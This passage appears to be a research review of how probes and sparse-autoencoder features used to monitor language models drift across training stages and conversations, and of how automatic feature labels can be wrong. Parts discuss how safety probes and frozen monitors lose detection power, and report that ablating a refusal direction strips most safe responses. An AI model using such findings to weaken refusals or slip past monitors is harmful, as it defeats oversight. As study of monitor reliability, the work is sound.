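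Representations also keep changing after a model has learned a task. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studied subject-verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, or chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. A constant test score is therefore weak evidence that a probe trained earlier still fits the model.

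Bayazit and colleagues used a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for several checkpoints but gives each feature a separate direction in each checkpoint. They measured how much each feature contributed to getting grammatical agreement right. Pythia's feature for the noun "woman" mattered at 1 billion training tokens, much less at 4 billion, and more again at 286 billion. A feature can lose its role in one task while the model still represents the concept, so this result doesn't show that the concept disappeared and came back. Crosscoders can also make a shared concept look as if it belonged to only one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traced this error to the penalty that keeps features sparse, and found that the error badly affected a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

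Larger models are hard to study in this way because few developers publish training checkpoints. Xu and colleagues list several model families with published checkpoints, including OLMo 2 (up to 13 billion parameters), but the developers of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 released none.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, seen through one dictionary

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, then often train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. These stages are much shorter than pretraining, so researchers can apply one fixed dictionary to every version of the model and see which features change.

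In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school maths (GSM8K), responding to harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools. Chopra then compared each copy with the original on the same held-out texts, using both the raw activations and the feature activations from the largest of Google's dictionaries for the model.

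| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Raw activations, layer 7 | Raw activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The figures are average cosines between the original and fine-tuned versions. By this measure, fine-tuning barely changed the raw activations, but it changed the features a great deal in the later layers.

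Raw cosines are bound to look high when activations have a large component in common. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part of length 10 that every text shares and a perpendicular part of length 2 that carries the content. If fine-tuning replaced the content with something completely different, at right angles to both, the cosine would still be

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 2^2} \approx 0.96.$$

Language models do have a few coordinates with very large values, which dominate raw cosines in this way. Feature cosines instead overstate drift, because a feature is zero below its threshold and a tiny change in the activation can switch it on or off. The real drift is probably somewhere between the two sets of figures, and neither set predicts how well a particular probe will work.

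Chopra used Neuronpedia's existing labels to identify which features had changed, and found that every task disturbed some features with no apparent connection to it. This also reuses old labels, which describe how the features behave in the original model, and the drop in feature similarity is a reason to doubt that they still apply. Chopra also concludes that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly, but by the similarity figures, WildJailbreak, like the other tasks, changed layer 22 far more than layer 7.

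Reinforcement learning seems to move representations less. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems and saved 13 checkpoints. They trained a single dictionary on activations pooled from all the checkpoints, so that it could include features that appeared only late in training. Most of the change was in about ten features. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.060 at layer 27, near the output, and 0.013 at layer 6.

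Features for arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas grew stronger, while features for the people, objects and units in the problems grew weaker. Du and colleagues then added the strengthened directions to the original model without reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% achieved by training. Accuracy ignoring format changed much less. When they trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy ignoring format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so a longer run also improved the reasoning.

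Other evidence supports this order. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent submission that applied frozen probes across the supervised, preference-training and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the frozen probes and freshly trained ones had appeared by the end of the supervised stage. However, all these reinforcement learning runs are small compared with those at leading companies, and nobody outside those companies can repeat the measurement on their models.

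A fixed dictionary can also miss concepts that fine-tuning creates. If the dictionary doesn't contain a new concept's direction, the concept ends up in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Pooling the checkpoints, as Du and colleagues did, helps only if the concept appears in the pooled texts often enough for the dictionary to learn a feature for it. They also trained their dictionary on the last token of each prompt, so a change that occurs only while the model writes its answer may have no feature of its own.

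Rotation is harder to deal with. If the model's direction for a concept turns 30 degrees away from the dictionary's, the feature's input falls by about 13%, because the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87. A researcher who sees the weaker feature may conclude that the model represents the concept less strongly, when only its direction has changed.

### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

Fine-tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. Many public dictionaries were trained on base models, and researchers routinely apply them to the chat versions. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested whether this is justified. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, then measured how much worse the model predicted text.

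A dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B reconstructed the chat version's activations almost as well as one trained on the chat version itself. It recovered 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for the chat dictionary. These percentages overstate how good both reconstructions are, because 0% means deleting the activations entirely, which raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. The base dictionary added about 0.10 to the loss and the chat dictionary about 0.09.

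Kissane and colleagues found two cases where the base dictionaries failed on chat models. First, the dictionaries couldn't rebuild unusually large activations, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks, so the researchers left out these tokens, which made up less than 1% of the total. For Mistral, further training on 5 million tokens fixed this problem, compared with the 800 million used to train a chat dictionary from scratch. Second, the dictionary for the first version of Gemma 2B did not transfer at all, apparently because chat training had changed that model's weights much more than usual.

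Google DeepMind got a similar result when it tested Gemma Scope. Dictionaries trained on the base model raised the prediction loss of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the tuned model did. The base-model dictionaries compared less well when the researchers measured how much of the activation each dictionary failed to rebuild. That measure also counts details that have little effect on the next token.

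In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the model from that of changing the text. They trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from ordinary web text to chat conversations, with the base model unchanged, increased the unexplained part of the activations by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added only 2% to 3%, so most of the increase came from the unfamiliar text. The increase was very small for Qwen2.5 in both steps, perhaps because its base models had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

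The dictionary can rebuild the chat model's activation well and still use different features than it uses for the base model's. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. Their dictionaries use 100 active features per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. They call this feature drift, meaning that the chat model uses the same features as the base model but in different situations.

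Refusal is the clearest case. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. Someone who chose refusal features by studying the base model would have mostly picked the wrong ones for the chat model, although the dictionary contained all the right ones.

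In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately two dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, one base and one chat, represent the chat model's refusal direction. The base dictionary's reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original direction, an error of about 31 degrees. The chat dictionary's reconstruction reached 0.98, an error of about 11 degrees.

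The extra 20 degrees could come from different training text as well as changes in the model, because Yeo and colleagues made the chat dictionary by training the base one further on a million-conversation chat dataset. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) held the model fixed by training two dictionaries on the same small Qwen chat model, and the one trained on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better. Together with Galichin and colleagues' figures, this suggests that much of the gap comes from the text the dictionary was trained on. Retraining an old dictionary on suitable text may be more useful than building a new one for every fine-tune.

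### Why a 30-degree turn can cost so little

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measures how far one direction turns and how much accuracy a frozen probe loses as a result. The study uses four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two successors of each. One successor is the developer's own instruction-tuned model. The other is a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on about 800,000 examples selected with its much larger R1 model.

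The probes separate safe from unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Both groups use the same alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another how to kill a person. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt, trained a probe on the base model, and applied it unchanged to the successors. Each test used types of prompt that the probe hadn't seen in training. Tsatsos also measured the angle between the two models' "safety directions". A model's safety direction is the difference between its average activations on unsafe and safe prompts.

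| Successor | Rotation | AUC of base probe on base model | AUC of base probe on successor | AUC of successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruct | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
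| Qwen2.5-14B, instruct | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruct | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. On a second set of prompts, which Tsatsos never used for training, AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

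Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than average. Under distillation, most of these turned about as much as the safety direction, and the one for prompt length turned further in every family.

Simple geometry explains most of this. Suppose that the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds, with the same spread in every direction, and that the centres are $d$ spreads apart. The probe scores each prompt by its position along the line between the centres. For a random unsafe prompt and a random safe one, the difference in scores is then normally distributed with mean $d$ and spread $\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive. If training turns the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$ while the probe stays put, the probe sees a separation of only $d\cos\theta$,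 so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The cosine of an angle $\theta$ falls slowly as the angle grows from zero. The next table starts from a separation of $d = 3$. Its last column gives $\Phi(d\cos\theta - 2.33)$, the share of unsafe prompts caught when 1% of safe prompts set off the alarm.

| Rotation | Separation the probe sees | AUC | Unsafe prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
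|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 17° | 2.87 | 0.98 | 71% |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.97 | 61% |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 80° | 0.52 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |

An 80-degree turn makes the probe nearly useless. A 30-degree turn lowers the AUC by less than 0.02, but it cuts the share of unsafe prompts caught from 75% to 61%, which would matter in a deployed monitor. The tests of frozen thresholds showed the same weakness of AUC, and here it arises even though the threshold is still correct.

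Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a good probe doesn't point exactly along the line between the centres of the two groups it separates. The centres can then shift relative to each other at right angles to the probe without affecting its scores. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, compared with the 82% to 86% that the angles predicted. This result is tentative because it covers only four model families, and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent pattern.

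Uneven spread can also make a probe work less well. Its performance depends on the distance between the centres divided by the spread along the probe. If fine-tuning doubled that spread without any rotation, a separation of 3 would fall to 1.5, the same loss as from a 60-degree rotation. Measuring an angle is therefore a poor substitute for running the probe on labelled texts.

The good result is partly due to the successors, in which safe and unsafe prompts were easier to tell apart than in the base model. In all eight cases, a probe trained on the successor did better than the original probe had done on the base model. This improvement hid some of the loss from transfer. The transferred probe did worse than the successor's own probe every time, though only by 0.006 to 0.033.

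Tsatsos also examined versions of the base models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning alone, but left them out of the main study because they had barely changed. The safety direction had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the original (a turn of less than 3 degrees), and AUC changed by at most 0.002. This fits the small drift that Du and colleagues found.

### Whether the probe was tracking harm at all

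If unsafe prompts contain words like "bomb" and safe ones don't, a probe could tell them apart just by detecting those words. Every newer model still has to represent the words it reads, so the probe would keep working after almost any update. Its stable AUC therefore wouldn't show whether the model's representation of harm had moved.

Tsatsos therefore trained a baseline classifier on the text of the same prompts, without the model's activations. The best version counted sequences of three to five characters and learned a weight for each. On XSTest it reached an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on the base models. The alarming words occur in both groups, so the probes must have detected more than the words.

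Results were less encouraging on the second set of prompts, which came mostly from OR-Bench, a collection of toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The text-only classifier scored 0.640, and the four base-model probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The Llama-3.1-8B probe beat the classifier by only 0.03. Tsatsos cites an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in which simple word counts detected malicious requests as well as probes did, and both failed on new kinds of prompt.

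On the base models, the base-model probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%. Distillation had preserved the ranking of prompts, but the default threshold evidently no longer suited the models. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary requests on the base models, so a team that tests its monitor only on everyday prompts could easily miss the false alarms on harmful-sounding ones.

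Part of what Tsatsos transferred between models was a detector of alarming language. Any study that infers from a stable probe that a concept has stayed in place should include a text-only baseline, which is easy to run. Stability is stronger evidence when the wording of the prompts doesn't reveal the concept.

### Why Duan's probes failed more often

These results differ little from Duan's on XSTest, the prompt set both studies used, although AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of Duan's LoRA tests overall. Duan used XSTest only for the refusal probe, the most stable of the four probes. The least stable was the privacy probe, and Tsatsos tested nothing like it.

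Duan counted every combination of layer and subsample separately, while Tsatsos averaged over eight groups of prompts, which can hide large drops. When Tsatsos fixed the layer for distilled Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell by only 0.019 on average, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. The last two would count as large drops in Duan's study. Each group has only 50 to 75 prompts, so some of this variation is noise.

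The token positions a probe uses may also matter. Duan used the last token of the prompt, and Tsatsos averaged the last eight. In chat models, the last tokens before the answer are special tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, and Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features are most active there. Fine-tuning on new answers might well change the representations at those positions more than in the rest of the prompt. Tsatsos avoided these tokens by using raw text without chat formatting. But position can't be the whole explanation, because Duan also tested probes on the response and found drops at least as large.

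Distillation is a far bigger update than Duan's small adapters, yet it did less damage. This may be because training on many subjects has to preserve most distinctions in the text, while a narrow fine-tune can distort the few that its examples involve. Duan's privacy probes fit this explanation, but the refusal probes don't, because they still worked well after safety training.

Bakker and Louizos's ordinary probes lost about 8 to 10 points of AUC on XSTest prompts after refusal fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B, so using these prompts does not guarantee stability. To settle the question, someone would have to test the same probes, at both token positions, before and after distillation and narrow fine-tuning of the same base model. Until then, Tsatsos's result is a reason to try an old probe on a new official release, but given Duan's result, the probe should be tested again after a custom fine-tune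 before anyone trusts it.

### Reversals within a single conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that representations of what is factual can reverse within one conversation while the weights stay the same. Changes from training and tuning come from new weights, so a team could schedule checks for them around updates, but those checks could miss changes within a conversation.

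Their main experiments used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with "Yes" and with "No" as the answer. A linear probe then learned to tell factual answers from false ones, using the activation at the answer token. To track the probe over a conversation, they inserted the questions after each turn and computed a margin,

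$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the false one. A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall, as they should. A negative one means that the probe has the two the wrong way round.

In a warm-up test, the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for false answers. The margin shrank after one turn and became negative after a few more. The same thing happened with a probe for ethical and unethical answers. This isn't very surprising, because the probe might have been detecting the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to identify the true answer whether or not the model was supposed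 to give it.

The improved probe still reversed when tested on two replayed conversations. One was an old conversation with another model about whether it was conscious, and the other was a role play in which a model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the probe still worked on general science questions, but the margin became negative on questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. A conversation with Gemma itself had a similar effect. When two characters argued for and against being conscious, the scores swung back and forth as they took turns. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

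Rotation of the whole space can't explain this, because it would have made the probe less accurate on science questions too. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to a role set up by the conversation and represents as factual whatever fits that role. The probe may also never have tracked the model's view of the truth, even after the extra training, and instead detected something like "what this speaker would assert". Either way, a probe used to catch false statements would label a false claim as true exactly when the conversation had led the model to accept it.

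The consciousness questions are a poor test of truth because some of them have no agreed answer, so the chakra conversation is better evidence. Lampinen and colleagues saw similar changes in other model families, and at every depth from about a third of the way through the network onwards. They also found that steering with a fixed direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

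Rechecking a probe after each update would miss these shifts if the test consists of single prompts. Testing general knowledge at the end of a long conversation would miss them too, because the representations of those questions stayed in place. The test set would need questions with known answers about the conversation's own topics, and a frozen dataset can't supply these for conversations that nobody anticipated.

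## Whether the labels were accurate in the first place

An old label can fail on a new model because the model's representations have drifted or because the label was already wrong for the original model. Suppose a researcher runs an old SAE dictionary on a successor model and finds that the feature labelled "travel" rarely activates on texts about travel. The researcher can't tell whether the label is outdated or was always wrong without running the same texts through the original model. If the feature rarely activates there too, further training didn't cause the mismatch.

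SAE feature labels are especially prone to errors, though people make labelling errors too. A language model usually writes each label from a few dozen examples, and there are far too many labels for people to check.

### How a feature gets its label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical labelling pipeline. They run 10 million tokens of web text through the model in chunks of 256 tokens and record where each feature activates. For each feature, they choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, mark the tokens where it activates and list how strongly. Llama 3.1 70B then reads the excerpts and writes a short description. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

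Some features are hard to label accurately because the labelling model is given too little evidence. In one Gemma-2-9B dictionary with 131,000 features, about 15% didn't activate at all on the 10 million tokens, so there were no examples to show the model. A feature that depends on something 100 tokens earlier is also hard to recognize from a 32-token excerpt.

A label's accuracy also depends on which excerpts the labelling model is given. Many pipelines include only the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this produces concise, specific labels that fit the strongest activations but often fail on weaker ones. Labels written from the full range of activations covered more cases, but some were too broad to be useful.

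### Scoring a label

Researchers usually check a label by testing how well it predicts the feature's activation on new texts. In detection scoring, a second language model is given the label and a mixture of texts, and must identify which texts activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't.

Two numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of texts matching the label that really activate the feature. Recall is the share of activating texts that match the label. Suppose the "travel" label matches 60 of the 100 activating texts and 2 of the 100 others. Then

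$$\text{precision} = \frac{60}{60+2} \approx 0.97, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{60}{100} = 0.60.$$

Both numbers depend on the choice of test texts. The table shows the same hypothetical feature under three tests. In the first test, all the activating texts come from the feature's strongest activations, and the label matches 95 of them. The third test uses 100,000 ordinary texts, and the feature is active on 100 of them.

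| Test texts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strongest activations, 100 other texts | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 100 activations of all strengths, 100 other texts | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 ordinary texts | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The first test would make the label look excellent. In the third, the label still matches 2% of the texts that don't activate the feature, but there are now 99,900 such texts, so there are 1,998 false matches and 60 true ones. The feature might really respond to insurance policies, many of which cover travel. Anyone who used the feature to find texts about travel would miss 97% of them.

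Random texts are too easy as negative examples, because most have nothing to do with the label or the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead used sentences close in meaning to the activating ones. This exposed overly broad labels, which they describe as a common fault of automatic labelling.

Other scores test labels in more detail. In fuzzing, the scoring model judges whether the feature is active on particular marked tokens in a text. In simulation, it predicts the strength of activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the texts. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the automatic scores are a useful but rough substitute for human judgement.

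### Good scores for poor labels

A label can score well even though the feature misses many texts similar to those that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with about a million features. For each sampled feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini a set of 15 excerpts that activated the feature and asked for 10 similar texts. Most features activated on most of the new texts. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

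People compared new texts that had failed to activate a feature with the original excerpts and judged 79% of them indistinguishable, against 83% for real activating texts. The failures therefore weren't due to flaws in the new texts. Tian and colleagues had filtered out rare features and those that didn't activate reliably on shortened excerpts, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled, so the figures provide little evidence about rare concepts.

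In an early trial, GPT-4.1-mini was given the feature's automatic label as well as the excerpts. The texts it wrote with the label were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. Datasets such as AxBench's, whose texts GPT-4o-mini wrote from the labels alone, may have the same problem.

A label can also describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, though the experts noted that some respond to plurals in algebra and others to plurals in scientific writing. Many labels here concern grammatical number, so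 the overlap is probably greater than in an ordinary feature dictionary. Detection scoring tests each feature separately, so it can't reveal this problem. McCann proposes asking the scoring model to distinguish texts that activate one feature from texts that activate a similar one.

High scores don't show that a dictionary found anything the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. Labels for these dictionaries scored 0.87, slightly below the 0.90 for normally trained ones. *DECODE* (2026) points out that a low score may result from a problem with the dictionary rather than the label. For example, a feature may activate on texts with nothing in common, in which case no label could describe it well.

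Most scores don't measure how a feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. They also scored labels by whether a language model could recognize the described effect in text written with the feature turned up. Features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this test than those with high ones.

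Neuronpedia changed its labelling method for a similar reason. The older method showed the labelling model the tokens that most activated a feature. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a replacement that also shows the tokens that follow them and the tokens the feature makes more likely. The old method labelled one feature "citation numbers", but the token after its strongest activations was always "8", and the new method labels it "say 8".

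### AxBench's features under a second test

AxBench, from Stanford NLP, provides the clearest evidence that labels were wrong from the start, because it tested the labelled features on the models they came from. It first used each feature to detect the concept in its Neuronpedia label. It then used the labelled training texts to pick the feature in the same dictionary that best matched the concept, and tested that one too. The table gives averages over the four lists of 500 concepts.

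| Method | Detection AUC | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature that carried the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Another feature in the same dictionary usually fitted the concept much better than the labelled one. Nobody had updated the models, so drift after an update can't explain the gap. A mismatch between base and instruction-tuned models can't be the main cause either. The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries came from the base model while the tests used the instruction-tuned one, but the labelled features did worse on Gemma-2-9B, where the dictionaries came from the instruction-tuned model.

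Two details weaken the result somewhat. Word counts did almost as well as the reselected features, so the GPT-written texts must contain giveaway words, and some of the better features may simply respond to those. Reselection also didn't improve steering, so a mismatch between label and feature can't be the only reason SAEs steered badly. Stanford NLP nonetheless says the labels were partly responsible, because Neuronpedia's pipeline tended to describe individual tokens and miss abstract concepts.

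Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering by starting from labels that people had written. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature of a Gemma-2-9B dictionary, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which the feature was active, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They measured fit by the harmonic mean of precision and recall, adjusted so that rare and common tags were comparable.

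They kept tags that appeared at least 50 times and features that passed a test of whether they influenced the output, then took the 50 best tag-feature pairs. When the tags came from several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline and far above AxBench's original SAE result, but still below prompting. As a check, they steered with 100 random features using their Neuronpedia labels and got results much like AxBench's original SAE result.

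This doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because several other things changed too. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best features, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts at random. Their chosen features still steered better than random features when given the original Neuronpedia labels. Arad and colleagues had already nearly tripled SAE steering scores by keeping AxBench's labels but dropping features with little influence on the output.

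Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. They say AxBench used one strength for all features, but Stanford NLP describes choosing a strength for each concept, so it's hard to know how much the separate tuning contributed.

Prompting doesn't use SAE features, yet it also scored higher with the tags, which suggests the concepts were easier as well. But on the score for whether the concept was present, SAE steering came close to prompting when both used the tags and fell well short when both used Neuronpedia's labels. Better matching between features and labels therefore probably accounts for some of the gain, though how much is uncertain. The method also didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

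The judge also sometimes misses a concept that is present, which makes a correct label look wrong. With an ornithology feature applied, the model described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches in Argentina, but the judge scored the response 0 for presence of the concept.

### The same sentence in another script

Even a label that fits its examples may hold only for text like those examples. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert one script into the other exactly, without changing the wording or meaning.

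Karne ran 300 sentences from news, travel and children's educational texts through Gemma-3-27B in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. The test used features that were active on both the English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose Neuronpedia label described a topic or meaning. A "miss" means that such a feature isn't active on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
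|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian text about four times as often as on reworded English. Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic script had almost the same number of misses at layer 16, but Cyrillic had about 35% more than Latin at layer 53. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. The pattern was the same with labels from either Claude Sonnet or Gemini Flash Lite, and in smaller Gemma 3 models.

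Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in training. The order of the miss rates fits this, since English is far more common on the web than Russian, and Russian is far more common than Serbian. The gap between languages is probably too large in these figures, because Karne chose features that were already active on English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this bias. Karne also read activations only at the last token, so a feature that was active earlier in the sentence but not there counts as a miss.

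Karne then checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept appeared in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other cases, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for some reason the label didn't capture. So some misses show a feature failing to detect its concept in Serbian, while others show that the label was incomplete even in English.

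A label's original limits are easy to mistake for ageing. If one team checks a feature on English text in an old model and another applies it to multilingual text in a newer one, the second team may blame the newer model for a failure that the first team never tested for. A change in subject matter can have a similar effect. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that Gemma 2 features for whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to new kinds of data.

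### Two dictionaries for one model

Retraining a dictionary can also make concepts seem to disappear. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two dictionaries shared only 30% of their features, even though both were trained on Llama 3 8B with the same text and had 131,000 features each. The researchers paired the features to maximize their overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match for both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

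On these figures, most features of an old dictionary would have no close match even in a second dictionary trained on the same old model. So if a researcher trains a dictionary on a new model and can't find an old feature, that doesn't by itself show that the new model has lost the concept.

Training more dictionaries only slowly increases the share of features that have a match. For a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M, two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. With nine, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865.

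If a feature has no match in another dictionary, that dictionary may still represent the concept through several narrower features. But any one labelled dictionary covers only part of what a model represents. If Google had trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries from a different random start, AxBench's 500 concepts per layer could have been quite different.

Dictionaries are more likely to include common concepts than rare ones. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others, and trained four types of dictionary on them. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. All four dictionaries still accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary is complete.

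### Neuronpedia's new labels and the old datasets

Neuronpedia has since replaced many of its Gemma Scope labels. It announced the change in a newsletter, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, apparently in November 2025, judging by the dates it mentions. The new labels come from a method designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cover these dictionaries:

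| Model | Features per dictionary | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 16,000 and 131,000 | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 16,000 and 131,000 | 9, 20, 31 |

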